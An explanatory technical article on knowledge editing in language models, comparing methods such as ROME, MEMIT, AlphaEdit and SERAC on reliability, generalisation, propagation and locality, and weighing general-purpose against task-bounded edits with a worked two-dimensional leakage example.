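# Task-Specific versus General-Purpose Knowledge Editing: When Edits Are Predictable and Contained Enough to Deploy

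## What a knowledge edit is and what it is supposed to leave alone

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques that change what a trained language model answers on one matter while leaving the rest of its behavior as it was. A language model stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. None of those numbers is an entry reading "prime minister: Theresa May" that someone could correct directly, so editing methods try to approximate such a correction.

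The example throughout is the British prime minister. Boris Johnson succeeded Theresa May in July 2019, so a model trained on text from before then will probably still name May. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same case to describe the goal of an edit, which is to make "Boris Johnson" the likelier answer without disturbing the answers to unrelated questions.

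Retraining a model on corrected text is the obvious remedy, but De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) pointed out in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* that few organisations can afford to retrain a large model, while facts such as heads of state and population figures keep going out of date. They added that a company may have analysed and tested a deployed model's predictions at length and want them to stay the same. Retraining in effect produces a new model, which has to be tested again. A year earlier, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) had a narrower aim in *Editable Neural Networks*. They wanted to quickly patch one serious mistake in an image classifier or translation system without changing its output on other samples.

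### Facts as triples

Most of this work treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the United Kingdom, the relation is "has as prime minister" and the object is Theresa May. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where the subject and relation stay the same and the object changes.

The notation does not show whether an edit replaces a fact or adds one, or whether it also covers the reversed statement. A country has one prime minister at a time, so Johnson's arrival removes May, whereas a new sibling joins the existing ones. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes modifying a fact that the model already encodes from injecting one that it lacks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in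 GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports that its method stores a fact in one direction only, so "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" need separate edits.

### Where an edit should reach

The edit scope is the set of inputs whose answers should change because of the edit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define it through the truth: an input is in scope if the edit affects its correct answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give the matching specification for the edited model. Write f for the original model, f* for the edited one and y* for the new answer. Then:

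- f*(x) = y* for every input x in scope
- f*(x) = f(x) for every input x out of scope

An edited model should answer questions outside the edit's scope as it did before, whether or not those answers were right. If the model had the capital of Namibia wrong beforehand, a perfect edit to the prime minister leaves it wrong. For a series of edits, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, define the old answer as the one the model gave after the previous edit, so changes too small to notice at each step could still add up.

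The in-scope line is too simple because, read literally, it makes "Boris Johnson" the answer to every in-scope input. Mitchell and colleagues also count "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" as in scope, and neither has Johnson as its answer.

The problem is worse in Wang and colleagues' survey, where two requirements contradict each other. Their formal definition limits an edit's scope to different wordings of the edited subject and relation, and requires every other answer to stay the same. Later, they also want an edit to change the answers to logically related questions, such as which party the new office-holder belongs to. That question is out of scope under their definition, so its answer would have to both stay the same and change.

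An edit's scope determines whether a given change in behaviour is a success or a side effect (any change outside the scope). The boundary is often unclear. For example, it is not obvious whether the edit should also change the leader of the Conservative Party. That post also changed hands in July 2019, but the triple doesn't imply it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so they train on inputs that people or automatic methods have already labelled as in or out of scope.

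### Four measures

Researchers split the specification into four measures, whose names vary from paper to paper and can be misleading. For example, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) follows a convention that defines "forgetfulness" as the share of valid old facts that the model retains.

| Measure | What it tests | Test question | Answer after a good edit |
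|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (efficacy) | The edited prompt itself | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Boris Johnson |
| Generalisation | Paraphrases of that prompt | Who is the UK PM? | Boris Johnson |
| Propagation (ripple effects, portability) | Other facts that follow from the edited one | In which town or city was the UK's prime minister born? | New York (previously Eastbourne) |
| Locality (specificity) | Answers outside the scope | Who is the president of France? | Whatever the model answered before |

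Yao and colleagues score reliability, generalisation and propagation as accuracy, the share of test questions on which the edited model's top answer is the intended one. They score locality as the share of out-of-scope questions on which the model's answer is the same before and after the edit.

Nobody can measure locality in full, because the out-of-scope inputs are everything else anyone might type. De Cao and colleagues replaced "all other predictions" with a finite sample, and later work does the same. A locality score is an estimate that depends heavily on which questions are sampled. In their 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues paired the prime minister edit with a question about Lionel Messi's team. An edit could pass this easy test and still cause the model to name Boris Johnson as president of France.

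The difficulty with propagation is the opposite one of knowing what ought to change. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the full set of facts that the model must add, alter or delete to match the new state of the world, and they call the size of that set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the local language. Giving the musician Prince another sibling is much less severe. A change of prime minister affects more facts than it may seem to at first, including the birthplace, spouse, age and predecessor of the prime minister.

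### Ways of making an edit

The methods fall into five broad families.

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new answer. With a single example it tends to overfit, which harms both generalisation and locality.
- Learned editors are small auxiliary networks that developers train to produce the weight change. De Cao and colleagues built an early one, and MEND is the best-known successor.
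- Locate-then-edit methods pick a layer and a token position (a token is a word or piece of a word), then change that layer's weights by a computed formula. Meng and colleagues' ROME is the model for most of them.
- Gated edits sit beside an unchanged model and apply only when a detector judges that the input is in scope. The 2022 paper by Mitchell and colleagues introduced the standard example, SERAC.
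- Facts supplied in the prompt change no weights at all: the model reads "the prime minister is Boris Johnson" before it reads the question.

MEND (Mitchell et al., 2021) starts with the fine-tuning gradient, which is the direction ordinary training on "Boris Johnson" would push each weight. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, so a network that turned one such matrix into another would be impractically large. But the gradient from each token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. MEND transforms these two vectors, which contain 20,000 numbers in total, multiplies the results back into a matrix, and subtracts a scaled version from the weights.

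Its training minimises a sum of two losses, L = c·L_e + L_loc, where the constant c sets the balance between them. L_e is low when the edited model gives the new answer to a paraphrase, and L_loc is low when the edit barely changes the model's output on an unrelated input. Training therefore targets both generalisation and locality, but only for the kinds of input in the training set. Because the unrelated inputs are drawn at random, the procedure plausibly protects facts about Messi better than facts about the president of France.

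### The test sets

Two datasets dominate the field. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) originally built one of them, ZsRE, to train systems that extract facts from sentences, as described in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. Crowd workers wrote question templates for 120 relations from the Wikidata knowledge base, and 1,192 templates passed checking. Filling in the names produced over 30 million examples. In the version used for editing, each record holds a question to edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated question to test locality.

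Meng and colleagues built CounterFact specifically to test edits. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false statement to edit into the model, such as that the Louvre is in Rome. The statements are false because editing looks easier than it is when the model already gives the new answer a fair probability. Each record also includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects (for the Louvre, other things that really are in Paris) and three openings for the model to continue freely.

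The measured damage from an edit depends heavily on which other facts are tested. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, Meng and colleagues found almost no change in ZsRE specificity, which was 24.2% before any edit, 23.2% after fine-tuning and 24.1% after MEND. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.1% to 40.4%, and MEND lowered it to 37.9%. They concluded that ZsRE's random unrelated questions detect damage poorly because it mostly affects related subjects.

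On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Yao and colleagues require the new object to be the most probable answer, so the two papers' success scores are not directly comparable. Even so, both datasets remain in use, for instance in *MetaKE* (2026), which presents a newer editing method.

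Neither set was designed to follow an edit's consequences very far, so Cohen and colleagues made RippleEdits, about 5,000 edits with test questions on facts up to two steps away. *SUIT* (2025) gives scores on 100 of those edits for AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method. The new answer carried over to other names for the same subject every time, to logically implied facts 21% of the time, and never to questions that reached the subject through another fact (an equivalent would be "Who is the prime minister of the country that contains Stonehenge?"). Other facts about the same subject, which should not have changed, were correct 59.7% of the time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 41% to 65% on that last test for edited LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 models. These edits concern famous entities, which makes them a hard case, but they show that a method can score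 100% on one measure and 0% on another after the same edits.

### Predictable edits and contained edits

General-purpose editing is meant to work for any fact a user might ask about. Task-specific editing stays within a declared domain whose inputs and correct outputs someone can list or check. Suppose a website uses a model only to fill in the field "head of government" for about two hundred countries. After the edit, a developer can run all two hundred and compare the results with a list. If the same edited model is used in a chat window, that check covers only a small fraction of what users will type. An assistant for parliamentary staff would fall in between, with a limited subject but unlimited wording. The weights are identical in all three cases, which differ only in how much of the edit's effect anyone can inspect.

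Before releasing an edited model in any domain, a developer would want to know whether the edit is predictable and whether it is contained. An edit is predictable if the developer can state its wanted and unwanted effects, with known error, before release. It is contained if its effects outside its scope stay under a stated bound.

Fine-tuning can be fairly predictable without being contained. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on CounterFact edits, reliability was 99.90% and generalisation 97.53%, but locality was 1.02%. Meng and colleagues had already described this failure, in which the edited model gives the same new output for unrelated subjects. The result is terrible, but anyone with those figures could guess that the edited model would also give the new output when asked who is president of France.

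SERAC shows nearly the opposite pattern. In the same tests on GPT-J, its locality was 98.89% on CounterFact and 99.90% on ZsRE, because the unedited model answers any question the detector doesn't flag. But on questions that depended on the edit indirectly, SERAC's accuracy was always below 20%, and it was 17.79% when the question used another name for the subject. The damage is small, but a developer can't tell from the average which questions about the new prime minister will get the new answer. Even this high locality holds only for the kind of question sampled. It dropped to 39.18% when Yao and colleagues put the edited statement in front of a prompt about a neighbouring subject.

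People who have looked at results like these disagree about what to deploy. Some think developers can edit any fact, and that better methods will control the side effects. Others would allow editing only in narrow tasks, where someone can list the consequences of an edit and check them before release. A third group would keep changeable facts out of the weights and put them in text that the model reads when it answers, so that developers could update the prime minister's name by changing a line of that text.

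## The case for editing any fact

Supporters of general-purpose editing argue that because users can ask about anything, a factual error anywhere in a language model will probably reach one of them eventually. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, point out that search, software development, decision support and education increasingly rely on the same models, while facts change and new products come out every day. They grant that retraining is the cleanest way to keep up, but their editor makes 3,000 edits in six minutes on one graphics card, using model statistics that a developer computes once and reuses.

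Developers also can't choose where the next mistake turns up. If a model has a drug interaction wrong, a tool that can only edit heads of government can't fix it. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wanted search models that keep up with breaking news and user feedback, and they expected authors and companies to want models that know about their own creative work or products. Nobody could list all these facts in advance. They also saw language models as having an advantage over conventional databases because they have no fixed schema, meaning no preset list of the kinds of fact they can hold. This advantage would be lost with an editor that works only from a preset list.

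The reasons for wanting such an editor don't show that one can exist. The technical argument is that a model stores facts about countries, athletes and companies in much the same way, so one formula can change any of them. If models stored each kind of fact differently, developers would need a separate technique for each.

### A layer as a memory

A language model represents each token by a vector, its hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it:

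h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the token's hidden state before the layer and h′ is its state afterwards. The attention output a brings in information from earlier tokens. The last term, m, is the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that handles each token separately:

m = Wk, where k = σ(W_in γ(h + a))

γ rescales the input to a standard size, W_in is the MLP's first weight matrix, σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and W is the second weight matrix. The methods below change only W.

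Meng and colleagues, who introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The vector k is a key, and Wk is the value the layer returns for it. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the matching values are the columns of V, then W is the matrix that minimizes the squared error between WK and V. In the running example, the key represents the United Kingdom, and the value encodes the model's information about it, including who the prime minister is.

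The key in this scheme represents only the subject. Questions about the UK's population and its prime minister therefore use nearly the same key, and editing the value can affect both answers. This is probably one reason edits often disturb other facts about the same subject.

### Causal tracing

A model has dozens of layers, so an editor has to decide which one to change. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find the internal states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is".

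1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "United Kingdom" before the first layer. The model loses track of which country the prompt is about, and "Theresa May" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher sets one hidden state, at one layer and one token, back to its clean value.

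If restoring a single state brings "Theresa May" back, that state carried the relevant information. A state's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the restoration run minus the probability of that answer in the corrupted run. The total effect is the answer's probability in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run, so it measures how much probability there was to recover.

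Across 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model is about to answer there.

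Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant ones to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of those MLPs. Later work used causal tracing to choose the layer ROME edits (layer 6 on GPT-J, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)), though that choice does not show whether tracing predicts the best place to edit.

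### ROME: one fact, one layer

ROME makes an edit in three steps. The subscript e marks the edited fact.

1. Compute the key kₑ. The exact key varies with the text before the subject, so ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of "the United Kingdom", runs the model on each and averages the keys at the last token.

2. Find a value vₑ that makes the model answer "Boris Johnson". ROME starts with a candidate vector z and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise L(z) = −log P(Johnson | z) + D(z). P(Johnson | z) is the probability of the new answer when z replaces the MLP's output at that token. D(z) measures how far the model's continuations of "The United Kingdom is a" have moved from the original ones, which discourages the edit from turning the UK into something other than a country. No weights change in this step.

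3. Change W so that the key returns the new value:

Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and r = vₑ − Wkₑ is the gap between the value the edit requires and the layer's current output. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C = KKᵀ summarises which directions the keys usually point in, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a column multiplied by a row. Of all the matrices that return exactly vₑ for kₑ, Ŵ adds the least squared error over the pairs already in the memory.

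The same formula shows how much of an edit reaches any other key k. Multiplying the weight change by k gives ℓ(k)·r, where

ℓ(k) = kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

ℓ(k) is the leakage. It equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that the edit misses completely. The keys for France and the UK presumably overlap, so part of the change meant for the UK also reaches France. The factor C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that are common in Wikipedia text and towards rarer ones. Leakage describes the output of one layer, and whether a given amount changes the final answer depends on the rest of the model.

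ROME's main results, from 2022, cover 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each tested separately. Reliability was 100.0% and generalisation 96.4%. Specificity on neighbouring subjects was 75.4%, less than three points below the unedited model's score. On GPT-J, the three scores were 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

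These numbers were impressive for a method that Meng and colleagues built to study how models store facts. They said that ROME edits one fact at a time and is not a practical tool for large-scale training.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts, several layers

Keeping a general assistant up to date would take thousands of edits. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well up to 10 edits and was deteriorating by 32. Their replacement, MEMIT, computes all the edits together. It looks for a weight change Δ that keeps the total squared error small over the old facts and the new ones:

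minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values already in the memory, K₁ and V₁ hold those of the new facts, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If training has already fitted W to the old pairs as well as possible, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap for one new fact. The formula needs only the summary C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, not a list of everything the model stored in training, which nobody has. MEMIT estimates C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over sample text. The number λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old facts get.

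*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) attributes the difference between the two methods to ROME having to fit the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the error on it along with other errors. For a single edit to a single layer, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kₑᵀC₀⁻¹kₑ. MEMIT's edit is therefore weaker, but its effect on every other key, relative to its effect on the edited key, is the same as ROME's.

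MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which on GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state z that would produce the new answer at layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3, and at each layer l asks for a share of the remaining gap:

share at layer l = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

L is the last edited layer, and h is the current hidden state there. Layer 3 therefore gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. The formula assumes that a change made at layer 3 has the same direction when it reaches layer 8, which is only roughly true. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, measured the cosine similarity between a change's direction at the layer where it is made and its direction at the last edited layer, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it was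 0.34 for the earliest edited layer and 0.72 for the second-last. MEMIT partly makes up for this by remeasuring the gap after each layer, but much of the change made at the early layers still goes in unintended directions.

The headline results are again from 2022. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with ROME applied one edit at a time, the scores were:

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
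|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 81.6% |

ROME's scores near 50% are about what guessing between the old answer and the new one would give. The 10,000 MEMIT edits took about seven and a half hours.

Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether an editor can handle any fact. If a formula worked only on similar facts, it should do worse on a mixture. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues mixed pairs of relations, with similar or different kinds of subject and object, in batches of up to 700 edits. The score on each mixture was close to the average of the two relations edited separately. This supports the general view, although users ask about a much wider range of facts than any two relations cover. Some relations were harder to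 edit than others, and every method they tested had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

### AlphaEdit: protecting a sample of keys

With MEMIT, fitting new facts better can mean damaging old ones more. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only weight changes Δ that have no effect on the protected keys K₀. These changes lie in the null space of K₀, meaning that ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns the same values for those keys as before, however large Δ is.

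The protected keys come from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, so K₀ has 100,000 columns. AlphaEdit works instead with K₀K₀ᵀ, a much smaller matrix with the same null space. It splits this matrix into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that shows how strongly the sampled keys use that direction. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Û and forms the projection

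P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying any proposed change by P removes the part that would affect the protected keys. That lets AlphaEdit drop the term for old facts from MEMIT's objective and minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new facts. The second penalises the size of the change, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ. The weight change that AlphaEdit finally adds to W is

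ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which comes from the size penalty. In the same notation, MEMIT's update for a series of edits is RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. Fang and colleagues describe the difference as one extra line of code. P doesn't depend on the facts being edited, so a developer computes it once.

In practice, eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats any below 0.01 as zero. Its null space consists of directions in which the sampled keys have very small components, so AlphaEdit protects even those keys only approximately.

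Fang and colleagues claimed in 2024 that the projection improves most locate-then-edit methods by 36.7% on average. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 with 8 billion weights, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.90% on reliability, 94.22% on generalisation and 67.88% on specificity. MEMIT scored 65.65%, 64.65% and 51.56%. On six general language tests, the AlphaEdit model's scores stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits, while those of models edited with the other methods had fallen close to zero by 2,000.

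The unedited LLaMA3 had a specificity of 89.48%, so AlphaEdit still lowered performance on neighbouring subjects by more than 21 points. A method that provably preserved all existing knowledge would not have lowered it.

For *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (June 2026) reran the published code and got nearly the same three scores on LLaMA3: 99.25%, 93.40% and 68.96%. The method also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where reliability was 99.80% and specificity fell only from 84.01% to 79.97%, but reliability on Gemma-2 was only 45.25%. They suspect the cause is an extra rescaling step after Gemma's MLP, which would break the assumption that a change to W reaches the hidden state unchanged. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that model scored near chance before any edit, so the result is weak evidence about the method. More worryingly, the edited models often wrote incoherent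 text while passing the probability-based tests, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the edits or a fault in the code caused this.

### A two-dimensional example

An example with two-number keys shows why protection can coexist with damage. Let the edited key be (1, 0). A protected key, (0.6, 0.8), is in the sample. Another key, (0.8, −0.6), belongs to a fact that is not in the sample. All three keys have length 1.

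In a plain rank-one edit, where C is the identity matrix, leakage equals the overlap with the edited key. This is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 for the protected key and 1 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.6) = 0.8 for the unsampled one. So 60% of the intended change reaches the protected key and 80% reaches the unsampled key.

Now project the edit away from the protected key. In two dimensions, only one direction is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), and it is (0.8, −0.6), exactly where the unsampled key lies. The projection matrix P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). For an exact-fit edit, the leakage formula becomes

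ℓ(k) = kₑᵀPk / kₑᵀPkₑ

For the protected key, Pk is zero, so the leakage is 0%. For the unsampled key, it is 0.8 / 0.64 = 1.25, or 125%. The edit can now use only the part of the edited key that lies along (0.8, −0.6), which has length 0.8. To still produce the full change, the edit has to be 1.25 times as strong, and the unsampled key receives all of it.

AlphaEdit penalises large changes, so it doesn't fit the edit exactly. For a single edit, the penalty adds 1 to the denominator, so the edited key gets 0.64 / 1.64 = 39% of its intended change and the unsampled key gets 0.8 / 1.64 = 49%. Both changes are smaller than with an exact fit, but the unsampled key still moves 1.25 times as much as the edited one. The penalty has less effect when keys are longer.

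| Type of edit | Edited key | Protected key | Unsampled key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one, C = identity | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Rank-one, C gives the protected direction ten times the weight | 100% | 9% | 118% |
| Projected, exact fit | 100% | 0% | 125% |
| Projected with size penalty, keys of length 1 | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Projected with size penalty, keys of length 10 | 98% | 0% | 123% |

The second row is closer to how ROME works in practice, because ROME estimates C from real text. ROME already protects common directions by letting rare ones change more, and AlphaEdit takes the same idea to its limit.

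The example is deliberately extreme. Real keys have thousands of entries, and an unsampled key will seldom lie exactly along the direction that an edit uses. Protection also extends to any weighted sum of protected keys, so a large and varied sample protects much more than its own 100,000 facts. But the proof covers only the sampled keys and their combinations. It doesn't limit how much an edit can change the output for any other key, and the projection can make that change larger. Leakage to unsampled keys may well be part of why AlphaEdit's specificity fell on LLaMA3.

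Ikram and colleagues object instead that AlphaEdit rules out too many changes. It holds a layer's internal outputs fixed, although users see only the model's answers. *CrispEdit* instead measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on a reference set of tasks and permits weight changes in directions where that loss stays nearly flat. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, these directions include all the ones AlphaEdit allows and may include many more. The extra directions give an editor a better chance of finding a change that does little harm. Ikram and colleagues report an average drop in capability below 1%. But a developer still has to choose the reference set, and a skill or subject missing from it is not directly protected.

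### What supporters still have to show

A triple doesn't specify which other answers should change, and nobody could list the consequences of every possible edit by hand. A general-purpose editor therefore needs a way to determine the scope of an edit on any subject, early enough for a developer to test the result before release. "Any fact" also has limits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues note that their method does not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematics or procedural knowledge.

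Supporters must also show that an edited model has learned the fact. ROME's search for a value mostly rewards a high probability of "Johnson" after a prompt about the prime minister, and a model that produced "Johnson" whenever the UK came up would score well on that. In one of the 2022 examples, after an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It is encouraging that the model used the new field in a sentence nobody had edited, but the vaccine claim is false, which makes the example hard to interpret. More recent methods have trouble with much simpler tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that nine of them failed when the word "not" was added to a prompt.

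Developers still need an upper limit on the damage that covers facts outside the protected sample and holds for as many edits as they plan to make. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that specificity declined steadily as ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated. Suresh and Hariharan saw AlphaEdit's scores drop at around 5,000 edits, though newer methods are intended for more edits. Before making 10,000 edits to a general assistant, a developer would want to know how far its answers on untested subjects could change, and neither a projection built from sampled keys nor an average score on neighbouring subjects provides that limit.

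## The case for editing only within a bounded task

Supporters of task-specific editing get around the missing limit by restricting what anyone can ask the edited model. For the website form that asks only for heads of government, it doesn't matter what an edit did to the model's answers about football. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer can list the consequences of an edit only in a closed domain, where someone can state the possible inputs and correct outputs in advance.
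2. A test suite can cover only the consequences that someone has listed.
3. A developer shouldn't release an edit unless the tests cover its consequences.

If all three are true, developers should release edits only in closed domains. Each premise is roughly right, but each needs qualifying.

### How far the premises hold

An open domain contains too many facts to list. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) use the number of items in Wikidata to estimate that the world has over 100 million notable facts. The real number is probably much higher, because those items are mostly people, places and other things with several facts attached to each. Pinter and Elhadad add that keeping a set of stored facts consistent after an update is NP-hard in some symbolic reasoning systems, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. A form with two hundred entries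 is small enough to avoid both problems.

A domain can also have a closed set of outputs but an open set of inputs. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) edited a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. Because nobody can list the documents that the court will produce next year, a developer can't state every consequence of an edit, though a lawyer could check any single answer.

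Unlisted facts do tend to go untested. Pinter and Elhadad worry most about obscure facts, which are easier to edit out of a model by accident and less likely to occur to testers. But a developer can estimate average damage without a list by replaying a random sample of past queries. If 300,000 sampled queries show no unwanted change, the true rate is below about 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). The edited model could still pass this test while getting a particular fact, such as a rare drug interaction, wrong every time. The premise about test suites therefore holds for specific consequences but not for average damage.

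The demand for coverage is the most debatable of the three, because developers release unedited models without testing everything users might ask. One reason to expect more of an edit is that it replaces a model people have already observed in use with one they haven't. How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake could do. For film trivia, a sampled error rate is probably enough, but for drug doses a developer would want to check every dose the edit could affect.

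### Critical errors in deployed models

The concern with serious mistakes goes back to Sinitsin and colleagues in 2020. Their examples were a self-driving car that misclassifies an image and kills a pedestrian, and a mistranslated sentence that gets someone arrested. They noted that practitioners often handled such mistakes with a lookup table that overrides the model on known problem inputs. A table is simple and doesn't affect other inputs, but it fails when the camera angle or wording changes.

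Their alternative was to train the model so that later edits would do less harm. At each training step, they simulate an edit by adjusting the weights until the model gives a requested answer. They then minimise

L = L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc

L_base is the ordinary training loss. The other two terms penalise failed edits and changes to other predictions, much as in MEND's loss, but here they train the model itself rather than a separate editor.

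An experiment by Sinitsin and colleagues supports limiting edits to one domain, although they didn't argue for this themselves. They made 1,000 edits to an image classifier, each correcting a photo of a kind that such classifiers usually get wrong, and measured how much each edit changed the error rate on 50,000 other images. The average change was 4.54 percentage points for an ordinary model. Extra training unrelated to editing lowered it to 1.62, and training on simulated edits with random target labels lowered it to 0.314. Choosing simulated targets that resembled the corrections these photos need lowered it further, to 0.146. Knowing roughly which corrections to expect halved the remaining change, and a developer is much more likely to know this for one task than for everything users might ask.

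### What makes a task bounded

A task is a reasonable candidate for editing if it meets five conditions:

- The inputs are recognisable. Software can tell whether a request belongs to the task, ideally from where the request came from rather than from its wording.
- The outputs are checkable. Someone has a list of right answers, or a cheap test for them. Pinter and Elhadad credit concept erasure (removing an attribute such as gender from a model's internal vectors) with this advantage, because researchers can verify it over a "limited pre-declared scope".
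- Few other facts depend on the edited one. The form asks who the prime minister is, but not where the prime minister was born.
- Edits are infrequent enough for someone to rerun the tests after each one.
- There is a way back. If an edit turns out badly, the developer can remove it and recover the earlier behaviour exactly.

The head-of-government form meets all five. The assistant for parliamentary staff would probably fail on recognisable inputs, because staff can phrase a question however they like. It would probably also fail on dependent facts, because staff would ask about the prime minister's party, predecessor and cabinet too.

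Edits that change a model's weights can be hard to undo. After thousands of weight changes, subtracting one old edit doesn't restore the model that would have existed without it, because the later edits were computed with it in place. Hartvigsen and colleagues also point out that weight-changing editors make it hard to trace which edits a model has had. The methods in the next part avoid these problems by leaving the original weights alone.

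### Putting a gate around an edit

A developer can build the boundary into the system instead of hoping that a weight change will respect it. SERAC, the method by Mitchell and colleagues, keeps each edit as text beside the unchanged model f. A scope classifier g estimates the probability that a new input x is in the scope of a stored edit z. If z* is the edit with the highest probability, the answer is

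- f(x), if g(z*, x) < 0.5
- h(z*, x), if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5

Here h is a second, usually smaller model that developers train to answer questions as if the edit were true. Since the edits are entries in a list, adding them one at a time gives the same system as adding them all at once, and deleting an entry undoes that edit.

With ten edits to a 770-million-parameter T5 model, SERAC correctly answered 98.6% of in-scope questions and changed 0.9% of out-of-scope answers. MEND correctly answered 82.3% and changed 18.7%. On a harder set, with true-or-false questions in scope and similar-looking questions out of scope, SERAC correctly answered 91.3% and changed 2.8%.

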